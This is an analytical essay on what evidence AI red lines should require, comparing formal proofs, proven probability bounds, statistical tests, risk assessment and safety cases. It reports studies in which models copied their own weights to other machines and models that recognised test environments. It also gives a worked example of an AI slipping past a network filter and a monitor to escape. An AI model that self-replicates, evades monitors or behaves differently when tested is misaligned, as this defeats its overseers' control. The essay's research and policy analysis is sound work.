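# Formal Proof or Statistical Assurance: What Evidence Should AI Red Lines Require?

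## What a red line is, and what could count as evidence that it holds

An AI red line prohibits a use of artificial intelligence, or a behaviour of an AI system, that its proponents consider too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Most rules for AI instead require a company to assess a risk, disclose it, or reduce it as far as is reasonable. A group of AI scientists proposed a list of red lines in 2024, the European Union has written several prohibitions into law, and a campaign that began in 2025 asks governments to agree on a common set.

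Even when people agree on a red line, they still need a way to know whether a particular system will stay within it. A developer could offer a mathematical proof, a record of tests, an estimate of risk, or an argument that combines them, but these kinds of evidence establish very different things.

### Uses and behaviours

A red line can restrict how people use an AI system, or it can restrict what the system itself does, whoever asked for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors drew this distinction between uses and behaviours in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (March 2025), with surveillance as their example. The EU's AI Act limits how people may use AI video surveillance, whereas a red line on behaviour would forbid an AI agent from spying through webcams even when spying would help it carry out a user's legitimate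 request. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, draws the same distinction for impersonation. A red line on use forbids people from directing a system to mimic someone, while a red line on behaviour forbids the system from passing itself off as human and must hold against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round its safeguards.

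Laws do not always follow the division. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces wording that covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it, so the supplier and the user can both be in breach.

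Red lines list forbidden behaviours instead of simply requiring AI to be safe. Russell's reason for this, which China Daily reported in January 2025, is that a general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that it is easier to write down a few things nobody wants than to define "safe". His examples were systems that replicate themselves without permission, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on biological weapons. The World Economic Forum article has a longer list of nine entries, including physical attacks on people, defamation, disclosure of private information and discrimination.

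Russell and his co-authors want a behavioural red line to meet three criteria. It should be clear, so the prohibited behaviour must be well defined and measurable. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, doing severe harm and plainly offending social norms. It should also be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, countries and times. They concede that some of the red lines they list fail these tests. Whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows and intends. Defamation law differs between countries, and so do the groups that discrimination law protects. Russell and his co-authors also want compliance to be difficult, requiring much more than a simple output filter, because they hope red lines will force developers to improve their safety engineering.

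The best-known political demand came a few months later, on 22 September 2025, when the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. According to the organisers' launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations signed the call.

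The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not set any specific red line. On its site, the organisers give examples, including self-replication, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular one. Critics replied that a call for red lines should contain some. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers, answered that exact wording is "pretty finicky" and has to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. This is a reasonable way to build a coalition, but it postpones the question of evidence, because nobody can test or prove compliance with a red line that has not been written.

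### Burden, standard and timing

Discussions of red lines often confuse three separate questions: who must supply the evidence, how strong it must be, and whether it is due before the system goes into service or only after something has gone wrong. Courts routinely distinguish the first two. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil suit, the burden of proof usually lies on the claimant, and the standard is lower.

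The proposals largely agree that the burden of proof falls on developers. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting of scientists in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), states that developers should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. The same sentence is much less definite about how strong the evidence must be. It lists "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as suitable means, though these differ greatly in strength. A developer with good test results and a developer with a theorem could both claim to have met the standard.

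The burden of proof also determines whom a high standard of evidence favours. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately in London to discuss unacceptable AI risks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that, on psychological manipulation, several of them objected that industry's push for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could mean systemic harms are never addressed. A demanding standard protected the companies in that dispute because the people alleging harm carried the burden, but the same standard keeps products off the market if the developer carries it.

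When evidence can be gathered depends partly on what the red line prohibits. Inspectors can test a capability before release, but a ban on misuse can be enforced only after someone has misused the system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes this point about national bans, most of which concern uses. Russell and his co-authors likewise expect penalties after the fact for forbidden uses, and a mixture of advance requirements and later penalties for forbidden behaviours. The case for advance evidence is strongest where the harm is irreversible, because a fine cannot restore human control over a system that has escaped it. Later checks are still useful, however. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a later IDAIS meeting in Venice that September, asks for a safety case before deployment and monitoring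 afterwards.

### One line, five kinds of evidence

One behavioural red line is that *the system never copies itself to another machine without authorisation*. This matters because a copy on a machine outside the developer's control keeps running after the developer has switched off the original. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory tests on deliberately vulnerable machines in which researchers had models copy AI systems to other computers. In some runs the models copied their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and in others they copied the weights of a different model.

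Any evidence about this line needs a specification, a precise statement of the property to prove or test. The English sentence is not precise enough, since it leaves unclear whether a model that installs a different model's weights has copied "itself". An agent with file system access could copy its own weights file, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes how a model could also write the code and training material for an offspring and train it from scratch. A rule that mentioned only the weights file would allow this. The Beijing scientists extended their own line to the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", which would cover such offspring but requires an agreed way to measure similarity. Authorisation needs a definition too, because an operator who tells an agent to keep a service running at all costs may or may not have approved a second copy. Even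 so, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* ranks self-replication among the easier lines to define because it consists of identifiable actions and outcomes, unlike "power-seeking", which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary helpful behaviour.

A **formal proof** is a deduction, which a computer can check step by step, that a system as mathematically described has a stated property in every case the description covers. For the copying rule, it would establish that the system makes no unauthorised copy in response to any possible input. No list of tests could cover every input. The World Economic Forum piece calls formal proof the "gold standard" for software. But the proof applies only to the system as described. If the description omits a network connection that exists on the real server, or the specification omits the training of offspring, the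 system can still escape even though the proof is valid.

Sometimes it is possible to prove only that a violation is improbable. A **sound bound** is a proven upper limit on a probability, valid if the stated assumptions hold. For example, the probability of an unauthorised copy within a year of service might be proven to be at most one in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three parts that such a guarantee needs: a specification, a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification within that world model. The world model need not describe everything, but it should cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For copying, the bound therefore depends on how accurately the world model represents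 networks, credentials and probably the people whom the system might persuade to help it.

**Statistical assurance** requires no world model. The developer runs the system many times, counts failures, and infers with a stated confidence that the true failure rate is below some figure. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced no working copy in the 85 runs in which it did not refuse the task. If its true success rate had been 3.5%, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes in 85 runs. The result therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate was below roughly 3.5% for that model in that set-up. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released four months later, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs.

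Another limitation of such tests is that the researchers told the models to make copies, so the results measure whether a model *can* replicate, while the red line concerns whether it ever *does*. A model that cannot copy itself will not cross the line. If a model can, the developer needs evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and tests may not provide this if the model recognises that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute encountered this problem, called evaluation awareness, in its *RepliBench* replication tests (April 2025), where some models noticed that their environment was simulated and then refused to complete the task.

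Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the risk of a meltdown, since they cannot deliberately melt down reactors to measure it. They break the accident into chains of events and combine the probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* lists the steps: specify the hazard, identify the events that could start it, estimate how often each occurs, work out which combinations of further failures lead from there to the hazard, and add up the results. Event trees trace how the plant responds to each starting event, and fault trees show which component failures disable a system.

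The same calculation can be applied to copying, here with invented figures. Suppose a system attempts an unauthorised copy ten times a year. It obtains its weights in one attempt in a hundred, gets them past a network filter in one in ten of those cases, and evades a monitor in one in ten of the cases that remain. Multiplying these gives 0.001 escapes a year, or one every thousand years on average. If a single stolen password both opens the filter and disables the monitor, the last factor drops out and the rate is ten times higher. NRC analysts pay particular attention to such shared causes. They also report a range of values for each outcome instead of one number, because reality is more complex than the model and their information is incomplete. The total leaves out any escape route that nobody thought of.

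In a **safety case**, the developer argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for the most capable AI models. It is mainly a way of combining the other four types of evidence. A case for the copying rule might claim that the model lacks some skill that replication requires, that the network would block an attempt, and that staff would notice the attempt and shut the model down in time. Tests could support the first claim, perhaps a proof the second, and drills the third.

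The conclusion of a safety case is that the residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards, is acceptable. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and whether each piece of evidence supports its claim for as long as the system is in use. The claim that a model lacks certain skills can become outdated particularly fast. The AI Security Institute offered RepliBench in 2025 as support for that kind of claim, reasoning that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate. About a year later, models were completing the whole sequence in Air and colleagues' laboratory. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely approves a decision the company has already made. Two people who both call for a safety case may also want quite different things. The IDAIS scientists in Venice meant a quantitative analysis that would convince the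 scientific community, which is a much higher standard than "safe enough".

### Three positions

This leads to three positions on what evidence to require. All three can require the developer to provide it before deployment. The first accepts only proof. Russell (2024), in the talk *AI*, called for "formal mathematical guarantees". The second allows some probability of failure but requires a proven limit on it. The third would allow release based on a reasoned case, built from tests and risk estimates, that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

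## The case for proof before deployment

Stuart Russell has made the fullest case for demanding proof, presenting it to US senators, AI safety researchers and the press. His argument covers both who must provide the evidence and how strong it must be, and the first part is much easier to defend than the second.

### From "safe" to red lines

Russell argues that people dominate the world because of their intelligence, so if they build systems more intelligent than themselves, they need some reason to expect that they will stay in charge. In the 2024 talk, he called it a "conceptual trap" to speak of making AI safe, as if an alien spaceship had landed on Earth and engineers had to make its unknown contents harmless. He would rather have developers build systems that are safe by construction, from components they understand and can analyse in combination. If they did this properly, he said,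 "we don't have to do any testing".

Because "safe" is so hard to define, Russell asks for proof only about behaviours that hardly anyone would defend. He had already done so in December 2023, when the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a US Senate forum on AI risk called for proofs that systems will not show "certain obviously unacceptable behaviors", such as self-replication, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information that bears on national security, and defaming real people. A system that crossed one of these lines would come off the market immediately. This would apply to every copy of an open-source system, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Russell added that a system could satisfy all these requirements and still do harm.

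Some of Russell's examples are better suited to proof than others. Self-replication is one of the easier ones to specify. Defamation is harder because it depends on whether a damaging statement about someone is false, so a proof that a system never defames anyone would need a formal description of the facts about every person it might mention. Russell chose these behaviours mainly because they are obviously unacceptable, and such behaviours can still be very hard to define mathematically.

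Russell puts the burden of proof on developers. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that society already regulates nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches by requiring the provider to show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. The industry's reply, as he described it a year later, is that nobody can make a high-confidence statement about the safety of AI systems, so requiring one would let China take the lead. He answered that the companies created this problem by choosing a technology whose inner workings they do not understand, and that the public does not have to accept a lower standard because of that choice.

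Russell illustrated this with an invented history of aviation. After the Wright brothers' first flights, investors lose interest in machines and put their money into breeding ever larger birds. Once the birds reach a wingspan of 150 to 200 feet, they can carry passengers, and the breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to certify them as airliners. The FAA replies that the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean in every test, and tells the breeders to come back when they can prove the birds are safe. The breeders lobby Congress instead, and Congress removes the rules.

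The story is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof, since nobody would want the FAA to lower its standard to whatever bird breeding can achieve. It is less convincing as an argument that the standard is reasonable, because its listeners already know that aeroplanes turned out to work. Russell cannot yet point to an equivalent for AI. His main candidate is the "assistance game", a mathematical problem in which a machine must serve people's interests while remaining uncertain what those interests are. He thinks one can prove, under certain assumptions, that people will be happy with the result. Another candidate is the "formal oracle", a system that only chooses the next valid step in a logical derivation, and so can report only true consequences of what people have told it. Russell thought oracles would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable, but he conceded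 in the same talk that assistance games were "still some distance away" from replacing products such as ChatGPT.

If no alternative is ready when the rule takes effect, a strict requirement for proof amounts to a ban on general-purpose systems until somebody invents one. Russell accepts that consequence. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* defends it with the example of nuclear power, where a regulator can insist on reliability that a prospective operator does not yet know how to achieve. On this view, the required level of safety depends on what people need to be protected, regardless of what developers can currently deliver. I find no flaw in that principle, but it does not determine how high the required level should be.

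### Attackers look for the failures

The same article on the OECD's site objects to statistical evidence mainly because a good test record reveals little about how a system behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. It points out that security researchers and criminals find jailbreaks through deliberate search, and that AI systems may find them too while exploring what they can do, so jailbreaks are not random errors. The article therefore calls testing for statistical error bounds "insufficient" and argues that systems should behave robustly on essentially all human inputs. It is a work of advocacy, with a disclaimer that its views are not the OECD's, and it invites readers to join the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Russell's research centre helped to organise.

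A failure rate that is accurate for ordinary users can understate the risk from people who are trying to break the model. Suppose that one in a million ordinary users' prompts would lead a model to help with a cyberattack. A developer who tests 10,000 such prompts has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. Someone who sends a million has about a 63% chance of finding at least one, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need far fewer. The attacker can then publish the prompt that worked, and the failure rate for people who copy it may be close to 100%.

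This is a strong objection to any failure rate averaged over ordinary use, but it does not rule out probabilities altogether. Cryptographers have dealt with deliberate attackers for decades, and they typically prove that an attacker with limited computing power has at most a tiny chance of success, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as they believe. The chance is never quite zero, because the attacker might guess the key. So a guarantee can cover the worst attacker and still take the form of a probability.

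### A system cleverer than its testers

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) considers an AI opponent that is more capable than any human attacker and cleverer than the people who examine it. Its central claim is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Other evidence gives no such protection, because tests can reveal problems but cannot establish that there are none, and a capable opponent can manipulate both the evidence and the people who judge it.

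The case for proof also relies on the fact that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be enormous. A proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, needs only about 300 lines of code, and its running time is proportional to the proof's length. People would therefore not have to understand the proof or trust whoever produced it. An untrusted AI system could write both a program and the proof that the program meets its specification, while people kept control of the specification and the checker.

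This is the most attractive part of their proposal, since it would let people use the work of a system whose motives they cannot determine. It also depends heavily on the specification, because an untrustworthy system could supply a program that meets the specification as worded but defeats its purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications with help from AI and suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

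Their paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas). To support this, they use Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since any computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one would then use it.

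If a finite machine has been described completely and no sequence of inputs leads it to a forbidden state, its safety can be proved in principle, because an exhaustive list of its reachable states would serve as a proof. But that list might be far too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not mean the machine is unsafe.

In this argument, every possible violation also counts equally, however hard it is to reach. If a computer opens to anyone who enters a long random key, an intruder could enter the right key by luck, so nobody can prove that intruders will never get in. Yet the chance is so small that no engineer would count it as a defect. Safety depends on whether an opponent could realistically find the violation, and the completeness theorem has no bearing on that.

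Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to discover useful methods and then having AI tools rewrite those methods as conventional code, which is easier to verify. They do not expect people to prove things about today's neural networks directly. Whether anyone can do this rewriting for a large model is a separate question, but they are emphatic that it would be worth having. They compare the cost with a world economy of about $105 trillion a year and ask whether human survival might be worth $50 trillion.

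### Proof-carrying code

Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro all favour enforcing a requirement for proof through proof-carrying code, a technique that the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. The owner of a computer publishes a specification that any program must meet. The developer supplies the program together with a formal proof that it meets the specification. Before running the program, the computer checks that each step of the proof is valid and that the proof applies to this particular program. If either check fails, the computer does not run the program.

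Computers now run almost any program unless they recognise it as malicious, whereas Russell wants machines that "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". These machines could at first require a digital signature from an approved producer, as many web browsers already do. But a signature shows only who made the software, so somebody still has to decide which producers to trust. A proof would remove the need for a licensing authority, because the machine could check the proof itself.

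Russell proposed building the check into hardware so that it would apply even to people who do not intend to obey the law. Governments cannot realistically police the spread of software, but only a few companies make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He also suggested that vendors release software that runs only on machines with the check, so that each new program would give people another reason to switch to those machines. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the idea beyond computers. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to make a virus, but neither the DNA synthesis machines nor the drones meant to spread it would operate without a proof of safety.

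Necula's method originally dealt with modest properties, such as whether a program handles its data types correctly. Proving that an AI system will never help to design a pathogen is a very different task. Russell acknowledged in 2023 that the technique was not yet in wide use and that the change would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users. He still supported it in December 2025, when he told an interviewer that chips able to check software were his best bet for stopping unsafe systems (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*).

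Proof-carrying code is this camp's proposal that most clearly requires a literal proof, because a chip can check a derivation but not whether a developer's test results are persuasive.

### How much certainty Russell asks for

Some of Russell's language suggests that he would accept nothing short of certainty. His July 2023 testimony warned that nobody knows how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that highly capable systems remain safe. He told Whitworth that advanced AI is like an aeroplane that takes off with all of humanity on board and never lands, and that nobody should get on unless "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job".

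When he describes what a regulator should demand, he usually asks for less than proof. In the 2024 talk he repeated the phrase "high confidence statements". Even the FAA in his story wants the birds to be safe "with very high probability" and to have "very few accidents over time", which is a statistical standard. He also wanted every system to have a violation detector that nobody can remove, and an off switch as a backup. He would have little reason to want these precautions if he expected a proof to be enough.

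The texts he has co-written, or that allies have published, are even less strict. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard but adds that "other approaches are possible" and suggests that certification might include a safety case. It also recommends built-in safeguards for when the safety case turns out to be wrong. The article on the OECD's site also calls for a "rigorous safety case".

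In the comparisons with other industries, too, "proof" means evidence that satisfies a demanding regulator. In the 2024 talk, Russell asked for the kind of "upfront proof" that regulators already demand for drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants, and Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to the approval of new drugs. But drug companies run clinical trials rather than prove theorems about their products, and the regulator judges whether the results are good enough.

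In his 2023 testimony, Russell predicted that researchers would eventually develop provably safe forms of AI, "which can then be mandated". Until then, he wrote, the world would have to depend on regulation and a strong safety culture.

Russell's numbers are the clearest sign that he would accept some risk. The firmest source is his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted at length in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He testified that the risk of extinction people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparable to the background risk from asteroids. He gave similar figures to Whitworth that month and at a conference in Munich in January 2026, according to a column in The New World, *Germansplaining* (2026).

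| Source | Acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown | Acceptable risk of human extinction | How far AI exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer, testimony | No figure quoted | About 1 in 100 million a year | Nowhere near meeting it |
| Whitworth, interview | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to a million times |
| The New World, conference | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 100 million | 10 million times |

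The extinction figure is fairly stable, but the meltdown figure differs by a factor of ten. Both meltdown figures are illustrations, and the limits nuclear regulators use depend on how they define the accident. The last column varies because Russell compares his limit with different estimates of the present danger. The factor of ten million follows from a one-in-ten chance of extinction, which some AI company leaders have suggested. The interview does not explain its smaller factors, but they would fit a risk of one in a thousand a year, roughly equivalent to a one-in-ten chance spread over a century.

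The risk of an asteroid impact is a better basis for the limit than the risk of a reactor meltdown. Extinction would be far more than a hundred times as bad as a meltdown, so a limit only ten or a hundred times stricter looks lenient. The asteroid comparison rests on a simpler idea, that AI should not add noticeably to the natural risk people already live with. In a population of about eight billion, a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations.

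A regulator could not apply this number directly to a red line. It covers the risk to humanity from all AI together, so if the risk were divided equally among a hundred systems, each would be allowed one in ten billion a year. It also concerns extinction, and a single unauthorised copy of a model would usually have much milder consequences. Someone would have to work out how often a given violation leads to catastrophe, then set a limit for that violation. The limit for defamation would presumably be much higher than the limit for self-replication.

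Russell's statements in 2026 are consistent with limits of this kind. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, he accused governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting companies gamble with everyone's lives, as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. That month he also told the Indian broadcaster NDTV, in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would require them to choose how much risk to allow.

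The demand is therefore mostly that developers justify, before deployment, a claim that the probability of failure is very low. Russell prefers formal proof as the justification, with good reason, because nobody can confirm a risk of one in 100 million a year by watching a system operate. The developer would have to derive the figure from an understanding of how the system works, and Russell testified that this understanding is missing. Asked for a reliable percentage for extinction risk, he replied that giving one is "very difficult partly because we don't understand how these systems work".

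Tegmark and Omohundro want something closer to literal proof, particularly for the software that powerful chips are allowed to run. But their list of research problems also includes methods for proving that undesirable outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits". A chip could check a proof of such a limit as easily as any other proof.

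## The case for a proven limit on the probability of failure

Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro have all endorsed a standard that tolerates some risk. In May 2024 they published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with fourteen co-authors, including David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, who led the writing, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. They asked developers of dangerous systems for a "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantee". A developer could prove either that the system never breaks a given rule or that it breaks the rule with no more than a stated probability.

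"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that tests alone are too weak as evidence of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. The paper takes civil engineering as its model instead. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Some modern bridges still collapse, so the comparison supports requiring good reasons to expect a low failure rate, not zero risk. Society would decide how low the rate must be by setting the yearly frequency it will tolerate for accidents of each size.

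### Specification, world model and verifier

The guarantee needs a specification, a world model and a verifier. Definition 3.1 of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the verifier to produce a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance" that the system meets the specification within the world model. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

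A developer does not need a world model to verify a rule that concerns only the system's outputs, such as "Never issue a command that uploads the weights file." But a system could obey that rule and still get its weights out with some other command. The red line on copying requires that no unauthorised copy exist on another machine. That is an outcome, so to verify it the developer needs a world model, which describes what each output would cause.

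The paper ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how far people can trust them. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited every cause-and-effect relationship in the model, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it is a valid simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The paper also ranks specifications, from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification captures everything people might want in every context. On that second scale, the copying rule would probably be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. A developer can also mix levels, using a strict model of the hardware and a looser one of the people around it.

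People are the hardest part to model. The paper suggests listing everything a person might do, without attaching probabilities, and requiring the verifier to show that the limit holds whichever of these the person does. A developer who cannot predict whether an administrator would fall for a persuasive message would assume that the administrator might. This is cautious, but it can make a useful guarantee impossible. If one deceived administrator could release the weights, the verifier would find no low limit until the developer changed the server so that one person's mistake could not release them.

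An appendix puts the definition in mathematical form. The system's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns to each pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which could be the probability of an unauthorised copy within a year. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Someone who demands zero risk permits only 0, while someone who accepts one chance in a million permits anything up to 0.000001. Both need the same three components and disagree only about the upper limit.

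### Eleven levels of verification

The paper also ranks verifiers by the strength of the assurance they give.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit and compare the results |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random content, to cover more cases |
| 4 | Chooses each new input in the light of the system's earlier responses, trying to make it fail |
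| 5 | Does the same while also watching the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples inputs in a way that would eventually cover every possible one, if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines that eventual coverage with a search that starts where failures look likeliest |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure |
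| 10 | Proves such a limit with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly sophisticated testing. Levels 6 and 7 come with a mathematical guarantee, but it applies only to a search that runs forever, which no real search does. On this scale, only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. From level 8 up, a developer who stops after a month can say something definite about what that month's work has not ruled out. Level 8 is the weakest of these because an attacker can search the inputs that remain uncovered.

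At level 9 the developer has a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Proof of perfect compliance is the special case where that bound is zero. Level 10 gives the same bound with a proof that people can follow. Being able to follow the proof matters less than it may seem, since a short program can check it.

A supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average, can be used to prove a limit on the probability of failure without listing every possible state of the system. The prover looks for a function that gives each state a danger score. The score must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in every forbidden state, and its expected value one step later must never be higher than its current value. Such a score can only rarely climb from near zero to 1. The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is at most the starting score, so a system that starts at 0.000001 has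 at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever breaking the rule. Finding a suitable function may be very hard, and the expected scores are only as accurate as the world model used to calculate them.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The paper, co-authored by Nora Ammann, distinguishes three kinds of guarantee that would give a regulator quite different things. Definition 3.1 is broader than the list of strong guarantees because it also admits an "asymptotic" one.

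A yes-or-no proof shows that the system obeys the specification for all inputs. A sound bound is a limit on the probability of failure that holds no matter when the developer stops work. More work might lower the bound from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the earlier bound would still be true. A third kind of guarantee is an estimate that converges on the correct bound as the developer uses more computation. It may be too low when the regulator reads it. A developer might report a risk of one in a million after a week of computing and one in a thousand after a month, and both reports would be consistent with the guarantee.

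The third kind is meant for cases in which nobody can find a proof or define the forbidden behaviour formally. Including it is understandable in a research programme meant to make progress on hard cases. But it is a much weaker condition for deployment than the other two, unless it comes with a limit on how far the current estimate could be from the truth.

### When the world model is wrong

All three kinds of guarantee hold relative to the world model, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build one that deserves such trust. The paper's answer is to include the chance of error in the guarantee, and a footnote gives a simple way to do so. Suppose that a developer has proved that a system obeys its specification for n steps, and has reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then obey the specification in the real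 world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed chance of completing 10,000 steps without a failure is only about 37%. The proof is still valid, but few people would accept that guarantee even for a household appliance. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance over the same number of steps is about 99%.

The 37% is a lower bound, not a prediction, because the formula treats every error in the world model as a violation. Most errors would probably be harmless. For example, a small error in how long a file takes to load would not by itself let the weights escape. A developer who could show which errors matter for the specification could justify a better figure.

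Very low risk limits still require extremely accurate models. An agent that takes 10,000 steps a day takes 3.65 million a year, so to meet Russell's figure of one in 100 million a year, ε would have to be about three in a quadrillion. Observation could not establish a number that small. It would have to come from the structure of the model, for example assumptions so cautious that the real world can hardly fall outside them.

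The formula also fits occasional errors in the model, as when a sensor gives a bad reading, better than consistent ones. If the developer has left a network connection out of the model, the model is wrong every time the system uses that connection, and assigning a small ε would be a mistake.

### Short horizons and a fallback

Because the guarantee weakens as n grows, the paper proposes verifying a system for a limited time. When that time runs out, the developer must verify the system again, and if verification fails, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. A shorter period also means the verifier has fewer possible futures to examine.

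Shortening the period does not by itself make a long deployment safer. With ε at one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 99% over a period of 100 steps, but it falls to 37% over a hundred such periods in a row. To improve safety, the developer can correct the world model between periods, and a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens during each period and stop the system when they diverge. If the monitor catches 99 of every 100 errors in time, the rate of uncaught errors falls to one in a million per step, and the guarantee over 10,000 steps returns to about 99%.

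Stopping is sometimes dangerous too. Nobody should switch off a self-driving car's software on a motorway, so the car needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe halt. In the paper's example, the backup has fewer rules to obey and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. The main controller might have to obey every traffic law, while the backup only has to avoid collisions. The simpler task is easier to verify, and the backup's guarantee can still hold when the main model's assumptions fail.

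For the copying rule, the safe state might be a server with its network connections cut. This would work well against an attempt that takes several detectable steps, but it would not stop a copy that had already left the server, so the monitor would have to detect the error before the transfer finished.

### Bounding harm with Bayesian estimates

Nobody can write down a world model for everything a general-purpose AI might affect. Bengio has therefore looked for a way to learn the model from data and still limit the risk of harm, even though many models will fit the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a committee. Every member has a theory of the world that fits the evidence, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest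 probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot exceed it.

The method's harm estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any reasonably plausible theory. It excludes implausible theories because a single one that absurdly overestimates the danger could block every action. To judge plausibility, it uses Bayesian statistics, in which each theory starts with a prior weight and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. The method ranks the theories by their current weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.

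Suppose that three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put the probability that an action will cause harm at 0.1%, 2% and 50%, respectively. The weighted average probability of harm is about 0.8%. With α at 5%, the method drops the third theory and reports 2%. With α at 1%, it keeps all three and reports 50%.

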